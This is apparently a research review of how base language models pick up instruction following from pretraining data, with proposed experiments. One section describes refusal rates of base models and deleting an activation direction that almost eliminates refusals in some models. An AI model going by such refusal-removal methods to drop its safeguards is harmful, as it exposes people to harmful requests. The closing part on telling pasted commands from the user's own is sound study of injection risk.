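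A model trained only on poems will write a biography when asked for one. The training still leaves small traces. A model trained on worked maths solutions ends many unrelated answers with four hash signs and a number, as those solutions do. It adopts their full style only when an instruction closely resembles a school maths problem.

The model trained on chess is the exception. When asked how the US states got their names, it replied with the moves of a game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because games start in so few ways, which makes the opening moves very easy to learn. But the chess data also contains nothing like a request, while the other four datasets all show a request or problem in words, followed by a response to it. If this pattern is what carries over to other prompts, narrow training teaches the model what kind of exchange it is in, which chess records can't do.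 An experiment could separate the two explanations by adding a sentence such as "Show me a game between these two players" to each chess input.

Hewitt and colleagues also removed their three hand-written rules one at a time. The win rate fell from 24.4% to 10.4% without the rule that makes stopping more likely as the response grows, to 14.3% without the penalty on repetition, and to 16.3% without the changes to 15 particular tokens. The two rules left in that last run only make the model stop sooner and repeat itself less, and neither blocks the labels that would start another request. They still raised the base model's win rate from 2.4% to 16.3%, so some of its losses must come from answers that ramble or loop rather than from a failure to answer.

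A 24.4% win rate is still not high. Hewitt and colleagues printed three of the adapted model's responses without selecting them for quality, and judged only one, an explanation of kickball, really good.

### Newer base models, and prompting instead of training

In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) independently ran the response-only experiment on four newer base models. Three students rated the responses to 805 instructions. A separate test, InFoBench, splits each instruction into individual requirements and counts how many a response meets. The trained models in this table learned from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and responses.

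| Base model | Not acceptable: untuned | Responses only | Instruction-tuned | Requirements met: untuned | Responses only | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 2% | 1% | 36% | 69% | 77% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 5% | 1% | 28% | 74% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 96% | 5% | 1% | 34% | 71% | 75% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 99% | 13% | 8% | 21% | 60% | 68% |

The raters rejected nearly everything the untuned models wrote, but those models met roughly a fifth to a third of the individual requirements. A result of "94% not acceptable" therefore does not mean that the model ignored 94% of the instructions. The rejection rate is high partly because the rating guidelines treat repeated sentences or unrelated content as unacceptable, so a model that answers well and then starts on a new request fails. Some requirements may also be easy to meet by accident, simply by staying on the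 subject.

Pairing instructions with responses does help. When asked for exam questions, each followed by keywords in brackets and separated by semicolons, the model trained only on responses put the keywords first and used commas. The instruction-tuned model got both details right. The models seem to learn the general idea of answering in pretraining, but to need pairs to follow detailed instructions accurately.

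An and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 news excerpts that GPT-4o had rewritten in the style of a friendly, conversational assistant. The model then answered a range of instructions appropriately, but its training data had still given it examples of the voice to use.

Prompting can achieve much of what fine-tuning does. Lin and colleagues (2024) got base models to follow instructions with URIAL, a fixed prompt that contains a few instructions and answers. They also compared base and tuned models token by token. Hewitt and colleagues report that the base model would have made the same choice for 77.7% of the tokens in a good response. Most of the differences are in stylistic tokens such as transition words, according to the summary in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025).

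When An and colleagues deleted the instructions from the URIAL prompt but kept the four sample answers, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B did about as well as before. The shortened prompt still opened with a statement that users write the queries and an AI assistant, whom the prompt calls "you", writes the answers. When An and colleagues reduced the prompt to the two headings and the user's query, the output stayed relevant but was much worse. Because this last change removed both the sample answers and the description of roles, the experiment does not separate their effects.

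### Refusals by base models

A model that continues a request with a refusal, such as "I cannot help with that", does not carry out the request, but it is still replying as the person who received it.

*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested three base models on 100 harmful requests and counted the outputs that opened with a stock refusal phrase. The base models refused 48% on average, against 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so these were not blanket refusals. On another set of harmful requests, *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found refusal rates of 48% for base Llama-3-8B, 35% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 16% for Mistral-7B.

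All of Kissane and colleagues' prompts ended with a label for the assistant's turn, which indicates that a reply comes next, so their results don't establish that base models take harmful requests as addressed to them. The models were also sensitive to the details of the labels. Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense when given the template of its own chat version, so the researchers changed the label "model" to "assistant" and added colons.

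A comment under their post describes a larger effect in Pythia 12B, an older base model. With plain user and assistant labels, Pythia refused 13% of the harmful requests. With an added opening line about a helpful, polite AI assistant chatting with a curious user, it refused all of them. This result is expected if base models imitate authors, since only the cues about who was speaking changed. However, many of these refusals were claims not to understand the request, and the comment gives no refusal rate for harmless requests under the longer prompt, so Pythia may have been refusing everything.

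Kissane and colleagues found a direction in the models' activations that separates harmful from harmless requests. Adding it made the base models refuse over 88% of the harmful ones. Deleting it almost eliminated refusals in Gemma 2 9B and the small Qwen 1.5 model, so chat tuning seems to have strengthened something the base models already had. The deletion did not work in LLaMA 1 7B. That model's web text predates ChatGPT, yet the model still refused about half the harmful requests, usually in a blunt sentence or two. Refusals in newer base models may come from chatbot text or instruction data in pretraining. Developers sometimes add refusals deliberately. *Safety Pretraining* (2025), for example, rewrites harmful web pages as dialogues in which an assistant declines.

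An and colleagues used refusals to test whether response-only training lets a model match responses to the right requests. They mixed 500 refusals into 1,000 ordinary Alpaca responses, again without instructions, so nothing in training linked the refusals to harmful requests.

| Base model | Harmful refused: responses only | Instruction-tuned | Harmless refused: responses only | Instruction-tuned |
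|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 88% | 92% | 32% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 91% | 24% | 34% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 49% | 89% | 12% | 24% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 45% | 90% | 14% | 34% |

The harmless requests are worded to resemble harmful ones. All four models still refused mainly the harmful requests, so they had learned from pretraining what kind of request gets refused. On this dataset, only Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate approaches those of instruction-tuned models. The other three fall well short, although An and colleagues describe the models' rates as approaching that level.

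### How much does tuning have to add?

These results revived an idea from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which suggested that tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues named the idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

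Nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" here, so supporters and critics could test different things. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restate the hypothesis in terms of program length. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P on T, given θ, ≥ δ }

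This is the length in bits of the shortest program P that reaches the target score when it can use the model. The program must contain whatever adapts the model, such as a prompt, training examples or extra weights. Standard software libraries don't count toward the length. The hypothesis is then that, for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program, a short one is enough once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so every measured length is an upper bound.

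Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied this to SmolLM3 3B and to Olmo 3 7B and 32B, mostly using checkpoints from the end of the first stage of pretraining. With an empty prompt, these models solved 2.6% to 29.6% of the school maths problems in the GSM8K benchmark. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. A 3,992-bit program raised the 7B model's score for English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

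Pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a longer program to follow instructions than to do maths. It took about 25 million bits, or three megabytes, to reach its best score of 68.5% on IFEval, which checks constraints that software can verify, such as a word limit. Its best score in maths took about five million bits. A network with random weights, after the same kinds of tuning, scored 26.6% on IFEval and only 1.1% in maths, so text can satisfy a fair number of IFEval's constraints without any understanding of the request. After full post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made hardly any difference. This drop in the length needed may be partly because the developers' post-training data included the training sets for both tasks.

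Critics of the original hypothesis pointed out that performance keeps improving well beyond the first few examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept this and include the target score in the definition, since a model may need little adaptation to score 70% but much more to score 90%. Chen and colleagues (2025) raised another objection. They retrained only a model's output layer, found that this was not enough for reasoning tasks, and concluded that tuning for reasoning is not superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that such retraining produces programs that are neither short nor effective, and they see no reason to limit "superficial" to what an output layer can extract.

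Suppose a model initially gives replies a probability of 0.001. Raising that to 0.999 multiplies the odds by about a million, so telling the model that a reply is wanted would take about 20 bits. The program for Olmo 3 32B is more than 200 times as long, which leaves ample room to encode that somebody is asking a question, along with much else about the task and the expected format. Its small size therefore fits the idea that the base model mainly needs to be told what situation it is in, but it fits equally well with the view that the program triggers a general mapping from problems to solutions that involves no speaker or listener.

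### Knowing what a reply looks like is not replying

Hewitt et al. and An et al. make a good case that pretraining teaches models which responses go with which instructions, but this doesn't show that an untuned model treats an instruction as addressed to it. Similarly, someone who has read thousands of letters to an advice column could write a convincing answer to one without feeling any need to reply.

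Averaging log probability over tokens can hide this difference. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary instruction tuning leaves the average log probability of the right response, given its prompt, almost unchanged. Tuned models do behave differently, but a model could go from almost never answering to nearly always answering while this average barely changes. For example, if tuning raises the probability of the first token in a 200-token response from 0.02 to 0.9 and changes nothing else, the whole response becomes 45 times as likely, but the average log probability per token rises by only 0.019 nats.

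The same paper finds that tuning lowers the probability a model assigns to the prompts. We would expect this if tuning makes a model less likely to write the user's part, but the paper does not test whether a tuned model writes fewer new requests after an existing one.

*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tests whether models keep track of things in a story. Instruction tuning raised the OLMo 2 models' scores by up to 52.4 percentage points when the test posed an open-ended question. It did not help on the implicit version of the test, where the 1B model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Here too, the untuned models evidently had the information but were bad at giving it as an answer.

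*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) tested Llama 3 70B and Kimi K2 on GSM8K without worked examples, and the tuned versions scored about 32% below the base versions. The base models used chain-of-thought decoding, which follows several possible first tokens and picks the continuation whose answer the model assigns the highest confidence. This method would help the kind of model described above, which gives a good answer some probability but does not choose it first. The result therefore supports the claim that base models can answer, but does not show whether they do so by default.

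Researchers still don't rely on base models to follow commands. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives its base models three worked examples before most questions because they "do not reliably follow zero-shot instructions" (instructions without examples).

A simple, direct test would be to give a base model a few hundred ordinary commands, with no labels, examples or description of an assistant, sample many continuations of each, and count how many carry out the command, refuse or do neither. Ouyang and colleagues give this kind of figure for a single question, remarking that GPT-3 answers it about half the time. Scores on standard benchmarks are a poor substitute. *No Second Run* (2026) compares checkpoints from one pretraining run. Between two of them, the average score before tuning fell slightly, from 61.41 to 60.76, while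 the average after a small amount of tuning rose slightly, from 66.22 to 66.83.

Whether models follow commands before fine-tuning probably varies a great deal from model to model. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tracks a related behavior, deference to the user, through the training of several open models. K2-Horizon 3.7B shows it from the first available checkpoint. Apertus 8B shows little of it through 15 trillion tokens of pretraining, and more only after fine-tuning. In OLMo-3 7B, the study's measure of deference rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, just as instruction data was added in midtraining.

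## Does the habit come from ordinary web text or from instruction data mixed into pretraining?

OLMo-3 7B became more deferential just as its developers began mixing instruction data into its training. If base models learn to answer requests from the same kind of data, then recipes, forum threads and exam papers may have little to do with it, and changing how a corpus presents them would not change the habit much. Three kinds of training text could be responsible:

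- Ordinary requests and replies, as in forum threads, FAQ pages and exam papers with worked solutions.
- Transcripts of conversations with chatbots, which people have posted on the web since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.
- Instruction data that developers add to pretraining on purpose.

A single model may have learned the habit from all three sources. Requests usually get answers in each of them, so the question is how much each adds to the total in the mixture formula.

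Some early models learned part of the habit without chatbot text or deliberately added instruction data. GPT-3 and LLaMA 1 were both trained on text that predates ChatGPT, yet GPT-3 sometimes answered questions and LLaMA 1 often refused harmful requests, which also means responding to them as if addressed. These results don't show how much of a recent base model's behaviour comes from ordinary text.

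Chatbot transcripts could have a large effect for their size, because nearly every request in them gets an immediate answer. Quality filters that favour chatbot-like text, such as DCLM-fasttext, probably raise the transcripts' share of the pretraining data. People also paste chatbots' answers into web pages without the questions. Much like response-only training, this would teach a model how an assistant writes but not which request it is answering.

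To measure the effect of chatbot transcripts, a researcher could train one model on a crawl from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and another on a later crawl. The rest of the web also changed over those years, so the comparison would need a third model, trained on the later crawl with the transcripts removed.

### What Olmo 3's developers added

Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases the data and checkpoints from every stage of training. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe three stages before any fine-tuning: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, midtraining on 100 billion, and a final stage of 50 or 100 billion that trains the model to handle long documents. The released base model went through all three. The table groups the sources in the midtraining mix.

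| Part of the midtraining mix | Share of tokens | Documents (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Flan (academic language tasks written as instructions) | 5.0% | 14.8 |
| Tulu 3 (instructions and responses for chat models) | 1.1% | 1.5 |
| Questions and answers made from Reddit threads | 5.9% | 101 |
| Questions and answers made from Wikipedia | 3.0% | 16.3 |
| Questions and answers made from other web pages | 5.0% | 10.6 |
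| Reasoning traces | 8.3% | 3.3 |
| Synthetic maths | 19.2% | 35.1 |
| Code | 20.0% | 27.9 |
| Web pages and PDFs | 32.4% | 25.0 |

The two instruction datasets make up only 6.1% of the tokens, but this understates how often the training text includes someone getting an answer. With the question-and-answer sets and the reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem step by step, the share is 28% of tokens and 62% of documents. The share of documents is higher because the Reddit items average only 58 tokens each. The number of documents may matter more here than the number of tokens, because a long web page and a short quiz question each give the model about one chance to learn what follows a request.

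The Reddit items are also hard to classify as either ordinary or added text. Ettinger and colleagues took posts and comments from academic forums, where people had been asking one another for help, and had GPT-4o mini rewrite them as multiple-choice questions. About two thirds of the long-document stage then comes from the same midtraining mix, so the model is trained on more of this data before its release as a base model.

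Ettinger and colleagues tested what the instruction data and reasoning traces contribute by training on an intermediate version of the mix with and without them, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The full mix averaged 50.7 on their benchmarks for base models, against 48.8 without them. Maths scores gained the most, rising from 43.1 to 48.7, while scores on multiple-choice science questions rose only from 63.6 to 64.9.

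This is the closest published experiment to the one we need, but it addresses a different question. It removed instruction data and reasoning traces together, and the large gain in maths suggests that the traces caused much of the improvement. Both mixes still contained the question-and-answer sets. The benchmarks measure whether a model answers test questions correctly, so they can't show whether it has become more likely to answer a bare request.

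The model may also have trained on some of the test questions. Flan consists of benchmark questions put into templates, and Ettinger and colleagues found complete validation or test sets of some benchmarks in their midtraining sources, which they removed only after running the comparison. They also found that such leaks do not always raise scores, since GSM8K scores were higher after the leaked questions were removed. Still, some of the 1.9-point gain may come from training on benchmark questions.

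### Instruction data without role labels

Another experiment by Ettinger and colleagues shows how readily a base model picks up the form of its late training data. They did short training runs on the Tulu 3 data in three formats. CruxEval tests whether a model can predict what a piece of code does.

| Format of the conversations | GSM8K | CruxEval |
|---|---|---|
| No chat template | 49.43 | 32.89 |
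| Chat template in ordinary text | 46.02 | 29.65 |
| Chat template with special tokens | 0 | 18.91 |

The models trained with special tokens kept producing those tokens in their answers. Most of the fall in scores occurred because the program that extracts the answers could no longer find them, so the zero doesn't mean that the model lost its ability to do maths. Ettinger and colleagues blame the new tokens, which the model had never seen in pretraining, rather than the template, since the same template in ordinary text did little harm.

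They therefore removed both the tokens and the template from the final mix, and separated the messages with blank lines. This was a sensible fix for the benchmarks, but it may have had a side effect they did not test. With role labels, a model could learn that requests get answers wherever the labels appear, and learn separately how often requests on ordinary pages get answers. Without labels, a Tulu 3 example looks like a web page where someone made a request and got a good answer. A bare request about tiramisu could be the start of such an example, so the instruction data should make the model more likely to answer that request too.

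If so, the effect of 6.1% instruction data depends heavily on its formatting. A developer who wants the base model to treat commands on ordinary pages as text would probably do better to keep markers around the instruction data, using plain words if special tokens cause trouble.

### Turning a whole corpus into requests and answers

Some researchers have added much more than a few per cent of instruction data. *Instruction Pre-Training* (2024) keeps each raw text and adds requests and responses about it. A model learns to write these from datasets that pair a passage with tasks, then writes them for ordinary documents. The result resembles a textbook chapter with exercises at the end.

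In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) replace the documents altogether. They started with about 18 million real user requests, from sources including forums, search engines and chatbot logs, and turned them into templates by replacing specific details with descriptions of what belongs there. A question about a noisy boiler might become a question about any appliance with any fault.

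A search model then finds templates that suit each document, and a small language model fills in the details and picks a passage that answers the request. Patel and colleagues aimed to copy at least 80% of each answer from the document. Another model scores the instruction-answer pairs from 1 to 5 and discards those below 4. On average, about three pairs per document remain and fit within the document's original length, each with plain "Instruction" and "Answer" labels.

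Patel and colleagues compared models trained on the same number of tokens from the same source documents, either in their original form or as pairs. The models trained on pairs did better than those trained on the original documents, or on documents rewritten with earlier methods, on three benchmarks that rate the quality of free-form responses.

So a model can learn to respond well from pairs alone. But the comparison changes more than the form of the text. The pairs leave out footers and weak passages, so the model spends more of its training on useful material. The templates also come partly from chatbot logs, so the training requests resemble those in the tests. And the experiment can't show where an ordinary base model gets the habit, because pairs could have a strong effect whether the effect of forum threads is large or small.

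### Models trained on text from before 1931

A corpus that ends before 1931 contains no web forums, chatbot transcripts or added instruction data. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter base model, talkie, on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They also trained a twin with the same architecture on the modern web corpus FineWeb. According to talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, the twin was trained on the same number of tokens and is meant for controlled comparisons.

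Levine and colleagues compared talkie with its twin on knowledge, language understanding and numeracy. Talkie did worse on average, though its results on core language understanding and numeracy were similar to the twin's. Leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap in knowledge. Levine and colleagues also tested pairs of old-text and web models on Python, with a few sample programs in the prompt. The old-text models solved far fewer problems, and their correct solutions were all either single lines or small edits to a sample program. For example, one model turned a function for encoding a cipher into one for decoding it by changing a plus to a minus.

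None of these comparisons measures whether the twins answer requests. If ordinary web text teaches the habit, the web twin should answer bare requests more often than talkie does. Even that result would not show whether the habit came from forums or from chatbot text, because FineWeb includes pages from before and after ChatGPT's release.

The talkie corpus also contains requests that get answers. Old books contain catechisms, letters and plenty of dialogue, and trial reports record lawyers questioning witnesses. The corpus mainly lacks the modern forms of exchange, in which one stranger asks for a piece of text and another supplies it.

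### Cookbooks, etiquette manuals and a modern judge

Levine and colleagues also made a version of talkie that can hold a conversation. To avoid modern instruction data, they drew requests and responses from old reference books with a regular structure, including cookbooks, etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals, dictionaries and encyclopedias. Cookbooks suit this well because a recipe's title can serve as the request and its steps as the response.

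This data was not enough to make talkie a good conversation partner. Levine and colleagues next had talkie respond to newly written prompts and trained it towards the responses that Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A last round of training used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

The finished talkie is a poor control because its training used a modern judge, which taught a base model with no knowledge of chatbots to produce answers that a chatbot rates highly. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic. After such training, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters answered in listicles.

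The starting score of 2.0 is more useful because all the training text up to that point came from old books. But it means little without a score for the web twin after the same cookbook training. talkie-lm's model list, *talkie 13b*, includes a tuned talkie but only a base version of the twin.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) kept modern text out of the responses more strictly in *A Language Model from 1913*. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913, almost 98% of them from library books. For instruction tuning, they limited each response to words from a particular old passage and a short list of function words such as "the". Their smaller dataset has 1,030 examples, including a few dialogues from catechisms and parliamentary debates. Claude Opus wrote the instructions for the single-turn examples, so those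 requests are still modern.

To build a larger set, Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM itself to write a question for a given answer. This produced 287,860 pairs whose questions also came from a model of the period, though it had learned to write them from Claude's examples.

They then asked several models whether they knew about a historical event and, if so, what it was and when it happened. A strict pass required the right year and a correct detail not revealed in the question. A relaxed pass required only some correct information beyond the question. The table covers events before each model's cutoff.

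| Model | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 2.9% | 8.8% |
| talkie, fully tuned | 34.5% | 53.3% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9% | 6.1% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on 1,030 examples | 3.6% | 20.5% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on 287,860 pairs | 6.2% | 20.3% |

The base models rarely gave a useful answer to a direct question. Fine-tuning on just over a thousand examples more than tripled TypewriterLM's relaxed score. Those examples probably taught it few of the events in the test, so it must have learned more history in pretraining than the base model produced when asked. This fits the earlier evidence that base models can contain an answer without producing it. Talkie's larger jump is harder to interpret because its tuning included conversations with a modern chatbot.

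Luo and colleagues did not put these questions to a modern base model of similar size, so their results don't establish that old text teaches facts but not the habit of answering. A modern model might fail just as often, in which case the absence of web forums would not explain the failures. Researchers could already check this by giving the same test to Talkie's web twin.

### Why old-text models may look worse at following instructions

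Models trained only on old text are weak in general, which could be mistaken for a failure to follow instructions. Talkie's base model scores 49.8% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending to a passage. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model trained on web text with about an eighth as many parameters, scores 48.8%. The software that transcribes scanned pages of old books also often misreads them. Levine and colleagues found that training on text from conventional scanning software gave only 30% of the learning efficiency of training on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

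Modern wording also puts historical models at a disadvantage. When Luo and colleagues rewrote 2,048 HellaSwag questions in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. A fair comparison of talkie with its twin would therefore word each request in both styles. Otherwise talkie might fail to answer "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" even though it would answer a Victorian cook's request for a sponge cake recipe.

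The tests of instruction following so far don't remove this difficulty. On 376 prompts that a historical model could reasonably answer, TypewriterLM with the smaller tuning set won 46.5% of comparisons against GPT-1900, which was trained on pre-1900 text and then tuned on a modern model's unrestricted responses. This suggests that responses in period language can teach the assistant's role nearly as well as modern ones, although TypewriterLM is more than twice as large, which may have made up for worse tuning data.

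Luo and colleagues also used 263 historically suitable prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of constraints that software can check. GPT-1900 met 15.4% of the individual constraints under strict scoring, and the tuned talkie met 22.6%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' random-weight network did better than both after tuning, though on a different selection of prompts. Scores this low provide very little evidence about whether a model understands that it has been asked for something.

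*Chronologic* (2026) shows more clearly where talkie struggles. The benchmark tests how well models represent the past, in part by having them fill gaps in old passages and write passages that could have appeared in a given context. The tuned talkie does better at writing than the other open-weight models and even GPT-4o, but it seems to have trouble with how complex the gap-filling questions are. We would expect this of a model that writes period prose well and has learned to answer, but has had little practice with detailed instructions.

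### Models trained on one register each

Another approach is to train models on modern web text, but only one kind at a time. Myntti and colleagues trained 1.71-billion-parameter models for 100 billion tokens each on individual registers, mixtures of registers, and the full HPLT corpus. They averaged each model's scores over nine multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
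| Pages labelled both how-to and informational | 46.5% |
| Full mix | 45.7% |
| Description of a thing or person | 45.2% |
| How-to instructions | 44.7% |
| Opinion | 44.7% |
| Narrative | 44.1% |
| Informational description | 43.7% |
| Interactive discussion | 43.1% |
| Spoken | 42.2% |
| News | 41.8% |
| Informational persuasion | 39.3% |
| Machine translation | 37.4% |
| Lyrical | 35.8% |

The full mix beat every main register, but hybrid pages, which count as both how-to and informational, did better still. How-to text was especially useful for questions about physical tasks and for choosing how a passage ends, but it was among the worst for general knowledge. The best result, 47.5%, came from equal parts of hybrid, how-to, descriptive and opinion text. Adding narrative lowered this slightly to 47.2%, and then adding forums lowered it to 46.4%.

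Removing forums from the training data on the basis of this table could weaken a model's habit of answering. Myntti and colleagues did not measure instruction following. Their benchmarks check which of a fixed set of answers a model ranks highest, so a model can do well without replying to anyone. The how-to model, trained mostly on text in which one writer gives step after step, might continue a request for a recipe with another instruction. The forum model might answer the request, even if it answers badly.

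One model was trained on each dataset, so differences of a point or so may be partly due to chance. If forum text matters, the two models should differ by much more than that in how often they answer requests. Anyone with access to the models could check this by giving both the same few hundred commands.

### Damaging one pattern in ordinary text

Even if the forum model answers more often, the replies may not be the reason, because forums differ from how-to pages in many other ways. Testing whether the replies are responsible requires removing them and leaving everything else unchanged. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) show how to run this kind of test for a related ability, in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. Ordinary text seldom contains lists of such examples, so they looked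 for something more common that might teach the same skill.

They suspected parallel structures, which are pairs of phrases in the same passage that follow a similar pattern. One of their examples pairs "mortality rates again in 2015" with "Infant mortality in 2013". To find such pairs automatically, they trained a model for one step on the earlier phrase and measured how much this helped it predict the last token of the later one:

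α = log p(x | c; w′) − log p(x | c; w)

Here x is the last token of the later phrase, c is the text just before it, and w and w′ are the model's weights before and after the step. A high α means learning one phrase helps with the other, so the two probably share a pattern.

Chen and colleagues replaced the last token of the later phrase in the highest-scoring pairs with a random token, then continued training four sizes of GPT-2 on the damaged text. Average accuracy on nine in-context learning tasks was 51% lower than for models that continued training on clean text. Damaging the same number of randomly chosen tokens lowered accuracy by only 1.5%. When they left exact repetitions alone and damaged other parallel structures, accuracy still fell by 38%, so the models were not just learning to copy.

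They then fine-tuned the models on 128 examples of each task. The models trained on damaged parallel structures now did about as well as those trained on random damage, scoring 62.4% and 62.1% respectively at the largest size. The first group could still perform the tasks, but had become worse at working out from examples which task to perform. An experiment on requests needs the same check, to show whether a model that doesn't answer a request is still able to.

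The drop in accuracy also shrank with model size, from 52% in the model with 345 million parameters to 38% in the largest, which has 1.6 billion, so the effect may be smaller still in the much larger models that people use. To limit costs, Chen and colleagues started from models that had finished pretraining. Replacing a pattern with random tokens can teach such a model to stop relying on the pattern, which is different from never having learned it. Their tests also all gave the model many examples, so they didn't measure how it responds to a bare request, which has none.

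### The missing ablation

No published study seems to have trained models from scratch that differ only in whether their ordinary text includes replies to requests, and then counted how often each one carries out a bare command. Without that experiment, nobody can say how much of the habit comes from ordinary text.

The simplest version would delete the replies, but that would also delete much of the corpus's informal, helpful prose. A model might then answer badly because it had never seen the style. It would be better to keep every request and every reply, and change only where the replies appear. A researcher could train these eight versions, using a crawl from before November 2022:

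| Version | Where ordinary replies appear | Added text |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | After their requests | None |
| Random control | After their requests, with an equal amount of other text moved | None |
| Swapped | After another request on the same topic | None |
| Separated | In different documents from any request | None |
| Intact with instructions | After their requests | Instruction data |
| Separated with instructions | In different documents from any request | Instruction data |
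| Intact with transcripts | After their requests | Chatbot transcripts |
| Separated with transcripts | In different documents from any request | Chatbot transcripts |

Training on replies separated from their requests teaches the model neither that a reply follows a request nor which reply fits. Training on swapped replies still teaches it that a reply follows, so it should still respond, but with an answer to the wrong question.

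The added text should come late in training. It should replace ordinary pages that contain no requests, so that all the models train on the same number of tokens. Instruction data could make up 6.1% of the last stage, as in Olmo 3, without reasoning traces or benchmark questions. A more ambitious experiment would test the instruction data with and without role labels.

The versions that combine separated replies with added text matter most for recent models. Suppose the models carried out the following shares of bare commands (the figures are invented).

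| Ordinary replies | No instruction data | With instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| After their requests | 20% | 70% |
| In separate documents | 4% | 66% |

Ordinary replies would raise compliance by 16 percentage points on their own but by only four when instruction data is also present, so a developer who wanted to change the habit should start with the instruction data. If the figure in the bottom right corner were 25% instead, instruction data would mostly be strengthening a habit the model had already learned from ordinary replies, and cleaning up only the instruction data would miss half the cause.

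Finding the replies is the hardest part. Forum software usually marks each post in the page's code, so the researcher should work from the original pages, before text extraction removes the usernames. Novels and interviews would need a classifier, which would miss some exchanges. Separating half the replies in one run and nearly all of them in another would show whether compliance keeps falling as more replies are separated. The researcher would also have to decide how to treat code comments and worked solutions, because the same person often writes both the request and the answer.

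To measure the habit, the researcher would give each model the same bare commands and count attempts to comply separately from successes, because small models will often attempt a task and fail. The response-ranking test would show whether a model can still match responses to requests. Briefly tuning every model in the same way would show whether each can answer commands once it has been trained to do so.

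Myntti and colleagues' setup would be large enough for a first attempt. Each of their models took about 84 hours (10,750 GPU-hours) to train, so eight models would need around 86,000 GPU-hours, not counting repeat runs to check whether the results were due to chance. That is a lot of compute for a university group but very little for a company that trains large models.

An experiment that needs much less compute could test the instruction data alone. Ettinger and colleagues routinely judge a new dataset by training a model on 5 billion tokens of it mixed with 5 billion of web text, then comparing the result with training on 10 billion tokens of web text. Anyone could do the same from the Olmo 3 checkpoint that precedes midtraining, using a smaller, more realistic share of instruction data and counting how often the model answers bare commands instead of measuring benchmark scores. This would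 not show what the model had already learned from ordinary replies, but the starting checkpoint's answers would give a first estimate of that.

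## How do models tell who is speaking when the text does not say?

A model has to work out which requests are meant for it, whether it learned to answer requests from forum threads or from instruction data. Suppose someone sends a chat model a three-line message. The first line is "Translate this into French", the second is "The engineer comes on Thursday, so please give Marta the spare key", and the third is "Sorry, I'm hopeless at languages."

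The user wrote the first and third lines to the model and pasted the second from a colleague's email. The message contains two commands, only one of which is for the model. The role label doesn't show which one, because it marks the whole message as coming from the user.

### Cues in plain text

A person can sort the three lines out almost without thinking, using cues that are all in the text.

| Cue | What it suggests here | When it misleads |
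|---|---|---|
| Style | The apology sounds like someone chatting | The pasted text is chatty too |
| Position | The opening line is probably the request | The user pastes first and asks afterwards |
| Topic | Languages go with translating, keys with the engineer | The pasted text is about translation |
| Layout | A line break may mark a new writer | The same writer starts a new paragraph |
| Explicit attribution | "This" points to the text that follows | Anyone can type "Email from Tom:" |

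If the cues are independent of one another given the speaker, Bayes' rule multiplies them:

odds after = odds before × (style ratio) × (position ratio) × (topic ratio) × …

Each ratio is how often the cue occurs with one speaker divided by how often it occurs with the other. A cue that is equally common with both has a ratio of 1 and changes nothing. A role label adds one more ratio to the product. Developers want this ratio to outweigh the others, since their software adds the label and nobody can fake it by typing. But a model has to learn how much weight to give the label. If the label favors one speaker by a factor of ten and the style favors the other by a factor of 200, the style outweighs the label.

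### Probing for the speaker

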